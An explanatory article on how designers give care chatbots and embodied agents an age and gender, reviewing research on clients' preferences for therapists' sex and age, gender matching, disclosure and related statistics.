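# Giving conversational agents an age and a sex: what care services gain and what stereotypes they risk

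## What does it mean to give a conversational agent an age and a sex?

A conversational agent is software that talks with people by text or speech. Health services and app companies use these agents to guide people through exercises from talking therapy, coach them on diet and movement, ask about symptoms and keep older people company. Designers often give an agent signs of a particular kind of person, such as a woman's name, a deep voice or a grey beard. An agent's demographic persona is the age and gender it presents to its users.

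Suppose a person tells an app that they have stopped answering calls from friends. The app replies, "That sounds tiring. What goes through your mind when the phone rings?" One version of the app attributes the reply to "Molly, 28", and another attributes the same words to "Robert, 62". Neither counsellor exists, but the person may still write a longer answer to Molly than to Robert, or return to the app the next week for only one of them. If so, a service has a reason to choose its persona with care. It also has to ask why that persona helps. If people confide in Molly because they expect young women to be gentle and patient, the service is relying on a stereotype and possibly strengthening it.

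*Embodied Conversational Agent Appearance for Health Assessment of Older Adults* (ter Stal, Broekhuis and colleagues, 2020) reports a Dutch experiment close to this case. Twenty people with an average age of 72 answered health questions from Sylvia, a drawn young woman, and from Egbert, a drawn older man with glasses and a beard. They rated Egbert as more authoritative (p = .03). No other ratings differed significantly, including friendliness, trustworthiness and willingness to follow the agent's advice. The result on authority is weak because, with sixteen separate comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one difference this strong about 39% of the time (if the ratings are independent). Twenty people are also too few to rule out modest effects. Sylvia and Egbert, like Molly and Robert, differ in both age and gender, so either could explain a gap between them. Separating age from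 gender takes at least four agents: a young woman, an old woman, a young man and an old man.

Sylvia and Egbert are embodied agents, meaning conversational agents with a face or body, on a screen or as a robot. A chat window headed "Molly, 28" is a conversational agent but not an embodied one. Software has no sex, so the text below uses "sex" only for people or when describing studies that use the word. An agent's gender means whether designers present it, or users perceive it, as female, male or neutral. The two can differ, since users often perceive a gender where designers set none.

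### How designers set the cues

A demographic cue is a single feature that signals age or gender. How a designer sets one depends on what produces the agent's sentences.

In a scripted chatbot, people write the lines in advance, and the persona can be changed without changing them. *Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021) describes a chatbot built around motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out the client's own ideas for change. Liao made nine versions. Eight had human names and faces (one was called Molly, though without a stated age), and the ninth was a robot called Robbie. The name and profile picture changed between versions but the script did not, so if participants warmed to Molly more than to Jake, the script can't be the reason.

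With a language model, which generates each reply afresh, the designer writes a character description that the model receives before the user's first message, such as "You are Robert, 62, a retired teacher, patient, with a dry sense of humour." Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows businesses that build on the model to give it a persona in their instructions. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe seventeen characters that run on the same model and differ only in their descriptions. Changing the description is a much less clean way to vary a persona than Liao's, because it can change the reply as well as the label above it. Brennan and Cheong met the problem when they were designing a male-voiced agent for an events platform and a colleague asked for a female alternative.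 Swapping only the voice would have left the agent's behaviour unchanged. Writing a separate female character would have given users a real choice, but the designers might then have made it warmer and more deferential because it was female.

A name is the easiest cue to add. The designer types it into a scripted chatbot's greeting or the first line of the description given to a language model. Names signal gender fairly directly, and because they go in and out of fashion, they also give a rough idea of age. They also signal ethnicity, which is why Liao chose names like Ebony and Antonio. An experimenter who changes a name therefore rarely changes only one perceived trait.

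Pronouns appear in the text around the agent, such as an app's description or a button that reads "ask her anything". Script and prompt writers can choose the pronouns in their own text but not the ones that users say. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) reports that people mostly called voice assistants "she", including assistants that offered a male-sounding voice. The exception was Google Assistant, which people mostly called "it". It had a female voice by default but no gendered name.

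Voice carries age and gender together, through pitch, pace and timbre. The designer's job is the same whether a speech program reads out a fixed script or a model's output. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, describes speech models that let developers filter a library of voices by pitch and perceived gender (female, male or neutral), and pick voices with labels such as "Youthful" or "Mature". Developers can also generate a new voice from a written description, and ElevenLabs' *Voice Design* recommends including age and gender. *How Can I Help You?* suggests that a female voice may well be a stronger cue than a female name in text, though this is a conjecture for later studies to test.

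The designer gives the agent a face by adding a photograph, a drawing, an animation or a robot's head, again separately from the words. Faces bring associations that nobody planned. Some of the Dutch participants took Egbert for a nerd, or for the sort of man who wears socks with sandals, and people also thought the drawing looked old and therefore unhealthy.

Clothing works similarly, and leaving it off can weaken a gender cue. *Conversational Agents in Therapeutic Interventions for Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2021) describes a team that kept a humanoid robot undressed, partly to make it look gender-neutral, and lowered the pitch of its female synthetic voice for the same reason. In half of the survey's 24 studies, the reviewers could not determine the agent's gender, even from the pictures.

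Scripted chatbots and language models differ most in their life stories. A scripted Robert has only the biography someone wrote for him, while a language model can make up further details, so two lines about a retired teacher may turn into a marriage, a bad knee and opinions about head teachers. This creates an honesty problem that a name alone does not. Anthropic forbids its model to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, even in persona. Liao's scripted agent told users without being asked that it was not real.

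Grammatical endings matter in languages that mark the speaker's gender. "I did it" is *zrobiłem* from a man and *zrobiłam* from a woman in Polish, so a Polish agent that talks about its own past actions has to pick one. A script writer decides once. A prompt writer can specify the form, but Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that language models have no stable grammatical "I" and often copy the user's endings or shift between genders. (This is an observation about how models behave, without a measured rate.)

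Language models also add writing style as a cue, which a fixed script holds constant. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, had 1,060 American adults chat with one of three current models under brief instructions that ranged from "very masculine" to "very feminine". Ratings of the chat partner's gender shifted with the instructions, but by less than the labels implied. The feminine instructions produced longer replies that included "aww" and "sweetie", while the masculine ones produced shorter, blunter replies. So a Molly and a Robert running on a language model would probably soon give different replies.

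### Where people meet these agents

The Dutch app, part of a wider platform that coached older adults on diet and exercise, put three standard questionnaires on general health, memory and nutrition into dialogue form. According to ter Stal and colleagues, people become less likely to fill in questionnaires as they grow older and frailer, but refuse face-to-face interviews less often. A care service might therefore use an agent with a face to get some of the answers it would miss with a paper form. *From robots to chatbots* (Łukasik and Gut, 2025) describes robots that assist older people, animal-shaped robots for children with special needs, and on-screen characters that accompany rehabilitation exercises. Developers of therapy chatbots have a further reason to create an appealing persona because, as Liao notes, fully automated programmes have trouble attracting and keeping users.

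Use of chatbots for mental health is already common. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody. A survey with slightly different wording had found 13.1% a year earlier. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 16% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health information or advice in the past year. These figures don't measure how many people used a designed character such as Molly or Robert. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of adults in a British sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional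 support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Three ideas behind most of the studies

A name above a message can matter even to people who know that a program wrote it. The usual explanation is that people react automatically to a machine's social cues, much as they would to another person's. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* traces this idea to Nass and colleagues, whose early experiments included gendered computer voices. Fadaei and colleagues told their participants from the start that they were chatting with AI, yet one still rated a partner as slightly masculine because its knowledge of martial arts sounded "like my husband or brother". This is only modest evidence of an automatic response, because the experimenters had asked for a rating. Some people also resist treating agents socially. One man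 of 78 in the Dutch study said that the agents were computers and that you could not call them friendly or unfriendly.

Similarity-attraction is the hypothesis that people like and trust those who resemble them. It predicts that a woman of 30 will like and trust Molly and that a man of 65 will like and trust Robert. It is also a main argument for gender matching, which means pairing a user or patient with an agent or therapist of the same gender. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a 2010 robot experiment by Bernier and Scassellati as a sign that the principle extends to machines, but adds that voice, appearance and context alter the effect of gender. A weakness of the hypothesis is that it doesn't specify which similarity matters, so it can't predict whether a retired woman of 62, who shares Robert's age and Molly's gender,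 would prefer Robert or Molly.

The remaining idea is that people judge others mainly on warmth (does this person mean well?) and competence (is this person able to help?). In many stereotypes, a group has more of one than the other. A familiar stereotype of older people, for example, is that they are kind but no longer very capable. In earlier research that Fadaei and colleagues summarise, people associated female-coded AI with warmth and emotional sensitivity, and preferred male-coded AI for technical tasks. People should then see Molly as a good listener and Robert as knowledgeable, although an age of 62 could suggest either experience or decline. These stereotypes can conflict with similarity-attraction. A man of 65 who wants comfort might prefer Robert because he seems similar, or Molly because he expects her to be warmer.

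### How studies measure an effect

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information. Researchers can measure its amount, depth or truthfulness, and these measures can disagree. In Liao's experiment, one participant wrote 27 words about a husband's surgery and the work of caring for him, and another wrote "I feel like a failure". The first answer is longer, but a reader scoring depth might well rank the second higher. Many studies ask people how comfortable they feel about sharing instead of measuring disclosure itself. Comfort depends heavily on the kind of information. On a scale from 1 to 100, Liao's participants averaged 66 for sharing their sexual orientation and 18 for their phone call history. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that, among the 34% of US adults who use chatbots for health reasons,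 29% were very or extremely comfortable with sharing personal health information and 26% were not comfortable.

Therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A client who scores the bond at 5 out of 5, agreement on goals at 4 and agreement on tasks at 3 has the same average as a client who gives 4 to everything. An agent can therefore raise the average by being likeable while the client still doubts the exercises. Liao's participants averaged 3.47 on a version of the questionnaire for technology, scored from 1 to 5.

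The odds of a behaviour are the share of people who do it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 25% of female respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, so their odds were 0.33. The odds ratio for females against males was 2.10, after adjustment for age and other traits. That puts the male odds at about 0.16 and the male share at about 14%, so females were roughly 1.8 times as likely to have asked, rather than 2.1 times. The gap between the two measures grows as the behaviour gets more common. Kirk and colleagues found that 44% of people chose to say goodbye to an AI after a month of conversations, with an odds ratio of 2.02 against people who had talked to it once. They call this twice as likely, but the share after a single conversation works out to about 28%, which makes it closer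 to 1.6 times.

A standardised mean difference, written d, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Liao asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how willing they were to continue with the agent, and the standard deviation was about 30. If Molly had averaged 66 and Robert 60 (invented figures), d would be 6/30, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.2, a randomly chosen Molly user would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Robert user about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

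### Liking, disclosing, continuing and getting better

A person may like an agent, disclose things to it, keep using it or get better, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Some connection is plausible, because holding back painful thoughts is stressful, feeling understood can bring relief, and nobody benefits from a programme they have abandoned. But Liao recounts the psychologist Kelly's argument that clients sometimes do well by keeping secrets, because they then believe the therapist thinks well of them. Continued use can also be a sign of dependence. Liao asked separately about alliance, comfort with disclosure and willingness to continue, but a single session of roughly 15 minutes can't show whether anyone recovered.

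Kirk and colleagues measured all four outcomes over a longer period. They varied how much a language model behaved like a friend, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of weekday conversations. The experiment didn't vary age or gender, so it can't settle anything about Molly and Robert, but it does show that people can like an agent more without a measurable gain in emotional or social health. On 100-point scales, the friend-like versions scored 5.4 points higher on likeability, 2.5 points higher on comfort with disclosure and 5.8 points higher on the intention to seek AI companionship in future. The effects on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) and social health (0.04) were not distinguishable from zero. Liking the agent and wanting more of it also diverged. Over twenty sessions, the friend-like versions' lead in how engaging people found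 them shrank from 11 points to 4, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Those who discussed personal matters felt 6.7 points more comfortable disclosing things, but finished the month in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

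## Do people want a human therapist of a particular sex or age, and does getting one help?

Researchers have studied clients' preferences for the age and sex of their therapists since at least the 1970s. The results are easy to misread, because wanting a certain kind of therapist, getting that therapist and getting a therapist who resembles you are different things.

Consider a woman with panic attacks who would rather talk to a woman. What she has is a preference. If the clinic asks her and then finds her a female therapist, that is preference accommodation, which means giving a client the kind of therapist or treatment the client asked for. If the clinic sends women to women and men to men without asking anybody, that is gender matching. Both policies give this client the same therapist. They would give different therapists to a man who prefers to talk to women, and a client who doesn't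 mind has no preference for the clinic to accommodate. So a study showing that many people have preferences doesn't tell us whether meeting them helps, and a study showing that matching achieves little doesn't tell us that accommodation achieves little. (Most researchers in this field write "gender" and mean only whether the therapist is a man or a woman.)

### Who has a preference

The largest survey comes from the public health service in England and Wales. Williams, Farquharson and colleagues (2016), in *Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome*, analysed answers from 14,587 people having talking therapy at 184 services. About 30% (4,252 people) said the therapist's gender was important to them. More people cared about the time of their appointments (73%), the venue (52%) and the type of treatment (52%). But services met the preference for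 gender least well. Of the people who cared about it, 58% felt they had not had enough choice, compared with 33% of those who cared about the type of treatment and 18% of those who cared about appointment times.

Women's odds of caring about the therapist's gender were 1.7 times men's. Gay, lesbian and bisexual patients were more likely to care than heterosexual patients, and Asian patients more likely than white patients. People over 75 had about half the odds of those aged 18 to 24. The questionnaire left out which gender people wanted, so we don't know how many wanted a woman. Only 19% of the patients who received it returned a usable answer, and they were older and more often female than patients in general. Because older patients were less likely to care and women more likely, the true share who care could be somewhat above or below 30%.

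The direction of the preference is better documented for men. Seidler, Wilson and Kealy (2021), in *Men's preferences for therapist gender*, report a survey of 2,002 Australian men, of whom 60.5% had no preference, 19.1% preferred a man and 20.4% preferred a woman. Men with a degree, men who were not heterosexual and men who saw themselves as more masculine were more likely to want a man, while severely depressed men tended to want a woman. A service that assumed men want to talk to men would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right among those with a preference.

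Women lean more clearly toward female therapists. American researchers asked 187 female college students to imagine a male and a female therapist with the same qualifications. The students preferred the woman and expected to feel more comfortable confiding in her. Their expected comfort also depended on the problem they imagined bringing. How much a student generally told people about herself made a difference only when the imagined therapist was a man. These were expectations, though, and students may be poor judges of how they would feel several sessions into therapy with a real person.

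The patient's problem also seems to matter outside the laboratory. *What Danish patients want* (2017) describes a survey of 159 patients at a hospital clinic for sexual problems. The therapist's gender was unimportant to 79 of the 108 men (73%) but to only 22 of the 51 women (43%). *The sociocultural and behavioural characteristics that patients want in psychiatrists* (Laugharne, Priebe and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 132 British patients with severe and lasting mental illness, in which 73% of the women and 75% of the men had no preference about a psychiatrist's gender. The comparison is only suggestive, because both samples are small and they differ in country and in the clinician's profession as well as in the patients' problems. But it fits an older Dutch household survey, described in the same paper, in which people had stronger preferences about a doctor's gender in the medical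 specialties that deal with intimate problems.

All of this evidence comes from what people tell researchers they want. There is also evidence of what they do on 7 Cups, a website where volunteers with some training ("listeners") chat with people who want support ("members"). Fang and Zhu (2022) interviewed twelve of its users for *Matching for Peer Support*. Members join a queue and can't pick a listener, and the site's rules discourage users from sharing personal details, but members ask for them anyway, usually at the start of the chat. One 20-year-old male listener described telling members that he was a boy and hearing that they wanted a girl, and an 18-year-old said that when he tells people he is male, "they just disappear". So some people will leave a chat and queue again to avoid a man, which is a stronger sign of preference than a survey answer.

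### Why they want one

Men's reasons sound similar whichever gender they prefer. Movember, the men's health charity that funded the Australian survey, reports in *Does Therapist Gender Matter When Working With Men?* that among men who preferred a man, 46% said they felt more comfortable opening up to men and 26% felt that men understood them better. Among those who preferred a woman, 69% mentioned women's greater empathy or feeling more comfortable opening up to them, and 15% felt less judged. Feeling "more comfortable" nearly restates the preference, while empathy and judgement are more informative because they are expectations about how a woman will behave.

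For *Gendered dynamics in outpatient psychotherapy*, Schweitzer, Schaffler and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Austrian women and, separately, their five male therapists. One woman found men "a bit alien" and was used to discussing difficult matters only with women. Another had no trouble raising menstruation with her therapist, but said she would talk about it differently with a woman, who might have had the same problem. A third would have preferred not to say much about sex. The women gave two kinds of reason, shared experience and embarrassment, and one can apply without the other. For example, a client might find it easier to tell a female therapist about a problem even if the therapist has never had it.

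The same women's accounts also complicate the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which predicts that people prefer someone like themselves. Four of the five saw some advantage in having a male therapist, mostly because he could tell them how a man might see their relationships. One had been to female therapists before and chose a man this time for that reason.

Therapists can also behave differently depending on the client's sex. One of the Austrian therapists admitted that he was more careful and more inhibited when discussing relationships with his female patient than with a male patient he had seen recently. A client who expects the therapist's sex to change the conversation may therefore be right.

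Some preferences look like stereotypes about warmth. *Surprised that men could Care?* (2026), based on interviews with male clinical psychologists in India, describes clients who were surprised when a man was patient or sensitive. One psychologist described a male client who seemed to do well in a session but still asked the receptionist the next day for a different therapist, because he felt more comfortable around women.

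On 7 Cups, safety is another reason to prefer a listener of a particular sex. All twelve people Fang and Zhu interviewed had encountered trolling or abuse on the site, the women more regularly than the men. One woman said many men had opened listener accounts to try to "hook up with female members". A woman who avoids male listeners after that may be avoiding a risk she has learned about first-hand rather than stereotyping men.

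Some of these reasons would carry over to software better than others, though users may also have different reasons for choosing an agent's gender. A chatbot called Molly has no experience of menstruation to share, and a designer who implied otherwise would be deceiving people. But users could expect empathy from a chatbot because it is called Molly, as easily as they expect it from a human therapist.

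### Does meeting the preference help?

In the English and Welsh survey, people who had the choice they wanted were much more likely to say that therapy helped than people who didn't. Williams and colleagues asked whether respondents agreed with the statement "this talking treatment helps me cope with my difficulties", and counted "not sure" as a no. The counts for therapist gender were:

| Therapist's gender | Helped | Did not help, or not sure | Share helped | Odds of being helped |
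|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important, enough choice | 1,519 | 223 | 87% | 6.81 |
| Important, not enough choice | 1,682 | 779 | 68% | 2.16 |
| No strong preference | 8,492 | 1,426 | 86% | 5.96 |

The odds of reporting help were 2.16 for people with an unmet preference and 6.81 for people with a met one, which gives an odds ratio of 0.32. Williams and colleagues describe ratios of about this size as "around 2–3 times less likely" to report help. That overstates the difference in shares, since the 68% of people with an unmet preference who reported help is only about a fifth lower than the 87% of people with a met one. People with an unmet preference were about two and a half times as likely *not* to report help (32% against 13%).

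In the bottom row of the table, people who got the choice they wanted did about as well as people who had no preference, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. If the figures reflect cause and effect at all, an unmet preference does harm but a met one brings no added benefit, so a clinic would gain nothing by encouraging indifferent clients to develop a preference.

But the survey can't establish cause and effect, because it was cross-sectional, with people answering all the questions at a single point during treatment. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, someone whose therapy is going badly may look back and blame the lack of choice. Suppose that 1,000 people mildly preferred a woman, all of them got a man, and 860 were helped, the same number as if they had all got a woman. Suppose also that all 140 people who weren't helped ticked "important to me but I was not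 given enough choice", along with 300 of those who were, while the other 560 decided on reflection that they had no strong preference. The "not enough choice" group would then contain 440 people, of whom 300, or 68%, were helped, which matches the survey's figure. The real sorting was surely less extreme, but a gap of this size could arise without an outlandish explanation.

There is also a hint in the data that something general is going on. Among people who lacked enough choice of appointment time, 65% said therapy helped, and for venue the figure was 67%. It would be a strange coincidence if seeing the wrong gender of therapist, at the wrong hour or in the wrong building, each did almost the same damage. A simpler explanation is that unhappy patients complain about several things, or that badly run services both offer less choice and deliver worse therapy. (Williams and colleagues did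 compare patients within services and adjust for age, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but they had no information about diagnosis.)

The Australian survey has the same weakness. Seidler and colleagues found that men who had seen a therapist of the gender they preferred were more satisfied, and that feeling less manly for attending therapy statistically accounted for part of the link. This mechanism is plausible, but a man who had a bad time in therapy might well report both being less satisfied and feeling less manly, whatever the therapist's gender.

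Experiments get around this problem by deciding at random who gets what they asked for. Two meta-analyses have pooled the results of many studies on this question. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift and colleagues, 2018) combined 53 studies of over 16,000 clients, though some of the studies were not randomised. Clients who got their preference were less likely to drop out (odds ratio 1.79) and had better outcomes (standardised mean difference 0.28). This odds ratio means that if 20 in 100 clients who got their preference dropped out, about 31 in 100 of the others would. The difference in outcomes means that a randomly chosen client who got their preference would do better than a randomly chosen client who didn't about 58% of the time.

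In *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes*, Windle and colleagues (2020) pooled 29 trials, all randomised, with 5,294 participants. Their result for dropout is close to Swift and colleagues'. The relative risk, which compares the shares who drop out rather than the odds, was 0.62, so 31 dropouts in 100 would fall to about 19. Clients whose preferences were met also had a stronger therapeutic alliance with their therapists, by 0.48 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error (0.15 to 0.82). Windle and colleagues found no significant association with depression and anxiety, remission or any other outcome they examined. Similarly, people in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked a friendlier AI more but didn't feel better.

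Differences in study design may explain why one team found better outcomes and the other did not. The benefit that Swift and colleagues measured varied with the design of the study and with how and when researchers measured the outcome, so the less rigorous designs may have inflated it. Randomised trials, though, may understate the benefit. As Williams and colleagues point out, people with strong preferences are often unwilling to enter a trial in which chance decides their treatment, and accommodation should matter most for them. The finding on dropout seems solid, since it holds under the stricter test. Whether accommodation improves symptoms is still an open question, because the lack of a significant effect does not show that there is none.

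None of this is yet evidence about a therapist's age or gender. Windle and colleagues looked only at preferences between treatments, such as one kind of therapy rather than another. Swift and colleagues included other kinds of preference, but few of the studies they pooled concern a therapist's demographic traits. They report that the type of preference made no significant difference to the benefit, but with so few studies on therapist demographics, the analysis would probably miss a benefit half or twice as large for gender as for treatment. Treatments also differ in what they do to people, whereas a male and a female therapist may do the same things. It's reasonable to guess, from evidence mostly about other preferences, that honouring a request for a woman reduces dropout somewhat.

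### Does matching help people who never asked for it?

Gender matching has attracted far more direct research. *Impact of patient–provider gender concordance on mental health outcomes* (Lanni, Denoncourt and colleagues, July 2026) is a scoping review, which surveys existing research without formally grading its quality. It covers 33 studies with 562,890 patients, but that total makes the evidence look somewhat broader than it is, since a single study of American veterans supplied more than 500,000 of them. Only one of the 33 was itself a randomised trial, and most compared patient–provider pairs that had formed in ordinary practice.

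The results were mostly neutral or mixed. Of seventeen studies of general mental health, Lanni and colleagues count two in which matching consistently helped both men and women, and one in which matched patients (Black Americans on low incomes) dropped out more. Most of the rest found no difference or mixed effects. In some, matching helped on one measure but not on others, and in one, matched women had stronger alliances with their therapists but matched men had weaker ones. Three of the five studies on depression and anxiety found no effect. Among the veterans, who had post-traumatic stress disorder, men stayed in treatment longer with a female therapist, but matching made no significant difference for women.

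One of the two consistently positive studies looks doubtful. In *Client-therapist dyads and therapy outcome*, Schmalbach, Albani and colleagues (2022) analysed telephone interviews with 1,212 Germans who had been in therapy. They found a trend towards better results when women saw female therapists, but only in psychodynamic therapy, which descends from psychoanalysis. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a more structured approach that works on thoughts and habits, women with female therapists rated their improvement in quality of life at 1.87 and women with male therapists at 1.92, on a scale where 1 is best. A gap that small could easily arise by chance. Schmalbach and colleagues concluded that it was not clear whether matching was an advantage. Setting this study aside leaves one consistently positive result out of seventeen, from 1974.

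Even if meeting preferences matters, we should expect matching to have an average effect near zero. Suppose (generously) that for the Australian men, getting the preferred gender of therapist is worth 0.28 standard deviations, as in the analysis by Swift and colleagues. If one clinic gave every man a male therapist and another gave every man a female one, 19.1% of the men would do better at the first clinic, 20.4% would do better at the second, and 60.5% would do equally well at either. The first clinic's average would be 0.004 standard deviations lower, a difference no study could detect. Asking each man and complying would help both groups. It would raise the average by about 0.055 compared with assigning therapists by coin toss, but a trial would need more than 10,000 men to detect that reliably. If researchers enrolled only men who had a preference, they could detect the 0.28 effect with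 around 400. Many of the mixed results on matching may come from studies that averaged the people who care together with the majority who don't.

The case for matching would be stronger for women, since more of them have a preference, usually for a woman. But even then, matching would be only a rough substitute for asking them what they prefer.

The clearest exception in the review is treatment for drug and alcohol problems, where two of four studies favoured matching and a third did so in part. In a study of 600 adolescents, matched patients stayed longer and reported a stronger alliance. In another, of 302 patients, matched pairs had higher rates of abstinence, though not of retention. In a randomised trial of 217 patients, heavy-drinking men cut down more after a brief motivational interview with a man. The fourth study, of nearly 1,000 patients, found no effect on whether people came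 back. Men seem to benefit more consistently than women. But the four studies measured different things, and because the review covered several diagnoses, one was fairly likely to stand out by chance. I would not base a service on this pattern, but it deserves a proper trial.

Disclosure shows a different pattern, which may be the review's most important result for anyone interested in confiding. In a study of people in treatment for substance use, both men and women were more likely to disclose physical or sexual abuse to a female interviewer. Matching interviewers to clients by sex would presumably have led some of the men to say less. This single study from 2001 is limited evidence, but several others in the review also found an advantage for women, with female therapists forming stronger alliances with clients of either gender. Lanni and colleagues consider three explanations: women may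 be more skilled at building relationships, clients may respond to the warmth they expect from a woman, or female clients may simply give higher ratings. Nobody has separated these yet. Giving an agent a woman's name might reproduce an effect that comes from clients' expectations, but not one that comes from the therapist's skill.

Ratings on 7 Cups are closer to ordinary life than most of this research, and they vary with the gender of the pair. Fang and Zhu analysed 195,832 chats that members had rated from one to five stars. Women rated male listeners 0.36 stars lower than female ones. Nonbinary members rated nonbinary listeners 1.19 stars higher than male ones, but that figure rests on few people, since only about 0.2% of members were nonbinary. These differences may misstate the effect of gender itself. Members can rate a chat only after it has gone on for a while or ended, so many of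 those who left on hearing "I'm a boy" may never have given a rating. Some of the low ratings for men must also reflect the conduct of certain listeners, since members complained of harassment. Fang and Zhu knew the gender of only about a fifth of users, and they inferred about half of those genders from what people had said about themselves in chats.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Trade-Offs for Online Mental Health Matching*, used records from a large peer-support site to simulate different ways of matching users with volunteers. Pairing teenagers and gender minorities only with volunteers from their own group improved outcomes for them but lowered satisfaction among users overall by 12%. Matching people by the topic they wanted to discuss raised average ratings by 6% across the site, reduced the share of chats in which someone blocked the other person from 5.86% to 4.26%,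 and improved outcomes for every group. Teenagers did better with topic matching than with the rule designed to protect them. These are predictions from a model of past behaviour, and real users might react differently. Still, they suggest that shared demographics are sometimes a proxy for something more specific, such as knowing what a divorce or a panic attack is like.

### Age

Far fewer researchers have asked about a therapist's age. In the British survey by Laugharne and colleagues, 28% of patients had a preference about their psychiatrist's age, and 73% of those (about 27 of the 132 patients surveyed) wanted someone between 40 and 55. Many more patients (61%) had a preference about experience, and most of these wanted a psychiatrist who had been qualified for some time. Some of the patients who wanted someone in that age range may therefore have been using age as a sign of experience,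 and might have been just as happy with an experienced younger psychiatrist. At the Danish clinic, age was unimportant to 87 of the 108 men and 27 of the 51 women, so it mattered slightly less than gender.

There is little evidence on whether meeting these preferences helps. *Older patients' perspectives on the therapeutic relationship with young psychotherapists* (Boschann, Staats and Wiegand-Grefe, 2024) is the closest look at an actual age gap. It is based on interviews with twelve German patients aged 65 to 86 whose therapists were in their mid-20s to mid-30s. Eleven described the experience as fundamentally positive. Several were glad that a young therapist took them seriously and didn't make them feel old. A 69-year-old woman said she felt less inhibited than with older therapists, whom she found stricter. A 74-year-old woman had been sceptical about getting a therapist young enough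 to be her son, but her doubts soon faded.

Some older clients liked their young therapists but still held back from them. Rosie, 69, adored hers, who reminded her of her granddaughter. Sexuality mattered to Rosie, but she couldn't raise it with the therapist any more than she could with her granddaughter. Richard, 79, was afraid of dying but never brought it up, preferring pleasant conversations with a therapist he found attractive. Violet, 80, carried on with an exercise that overwhelmed her because her therapist was trying so hard and she didn't want to disappoint him. In each case, the warmth of the relationship seems to have been part of what kept the client from speaking up. A satisfaction questionnaire would not have detected this, and a count of words disclosed might not have either, since Richard was evidently happy to talk.

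One patient did leave her therapist. Daisy, 71, had survived sexual abuse and political imprisonment in East Germany, and felt that her young male therapist didn't believe her. She thought he would have made "a lovely son-in-law" but not a therapist, and she blamed this at least partly on his age. Yet she then formed a strong bond with another young therapist, a woman, so youth alone can't explain why the first relationship failed. His gender, his West German background (as she saw it) and his reaction to her story may all have contributed, but one case can't show which mattered. The sample also probably leans towards satisfied patients, because therapists passed on the invitation, and the interviewer was herself a 31-year-old psychologist.

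Age gaps can also hinder therapy in the other direction. One of the Austrian women had to explain online dating to her therapist, who had started calling a man she had known for a week "a relationship". He found the explanation instructive, but it's less clear how it helped her.

The only large-scale data on age come from 7 Cups, where Fang and Zhu compared each member's rating with the age difference between the pair. Younger members gave similar ratings whatever the gap. Members over 45 gave an average of 3.77 stars to listeners at least 11 years younger than themselves, 4.3 to those up to ten years older and 4.2 to those older still. Older members seem to have minded having a much younger listener. A general preference for people their own age would also have lowered their ratings of much older listeners, and if older listeners were simply better at the job, they would have got higher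 ratings from younger members too. A woman of 53 explained that young listeners wanted to talk about their demanding parents, when she was that parent, and that she would almost end up becoming the listener herself. A 19-year-old listener said that she sent older people with serious problems to somebody else because she didn't feel capable of helping them.

Professional training might close some of that gap, as it seems to have done for most of the patients in Berlin. But those patients' therapists were at least in their mid-20s, while a quarter of the listeners on 7 Cups were 18 or younger. Neither study randomly assigned people to a younger or older helper or measured whether people recovered.

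## Which age and gender do people choose for a care agent, and why?

An app can offer every user a male or female coach at almost no extra cost, while a clinic can offer only the therapists it employs. In *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Six, Schlesener and colleagues, 2025), 209 American college students, about 20 years old, used an app called AirHeart every other day for two weeks. A virtual coach took them through short lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy. Before starting, each student had to make the coach either masculine or feminine, and could also design its face, hair, body and clothes.

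The researchers randomised whether the coach moved or stood still, and whether it asked questions aloud and took spoken answers, but they did not randomise its gender. Average depression scores fell slightly over the two weeks, from 6.35 to 5.50 on a scale from 0 to 24. Because everybody used the app, the trial can't show that the app caused the fall. Neither movement nor conversation made a significant difference to the scores, though students with a moving coach found the app far easier and more satisfying to use.

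In all, 175 students (84%) chose a female coach and 34 chose a male one, but the 84% partly reflects the fact that most of the students were women. Of the 168 women, 165 chose a female coach. Of the 39 men, 31 chose a male one, and both nonbinary students chose a female one. (The paper's table of participants swaps the numbers of men and women, but the choices add up only with the numbers given here.) If half the students had been men and half women, and each group had chosen in the same proportions, about 59% would have chosen a female coach. An app that gave everyone a female coach because 84% of these students chose one would go against the choice of four in five men.

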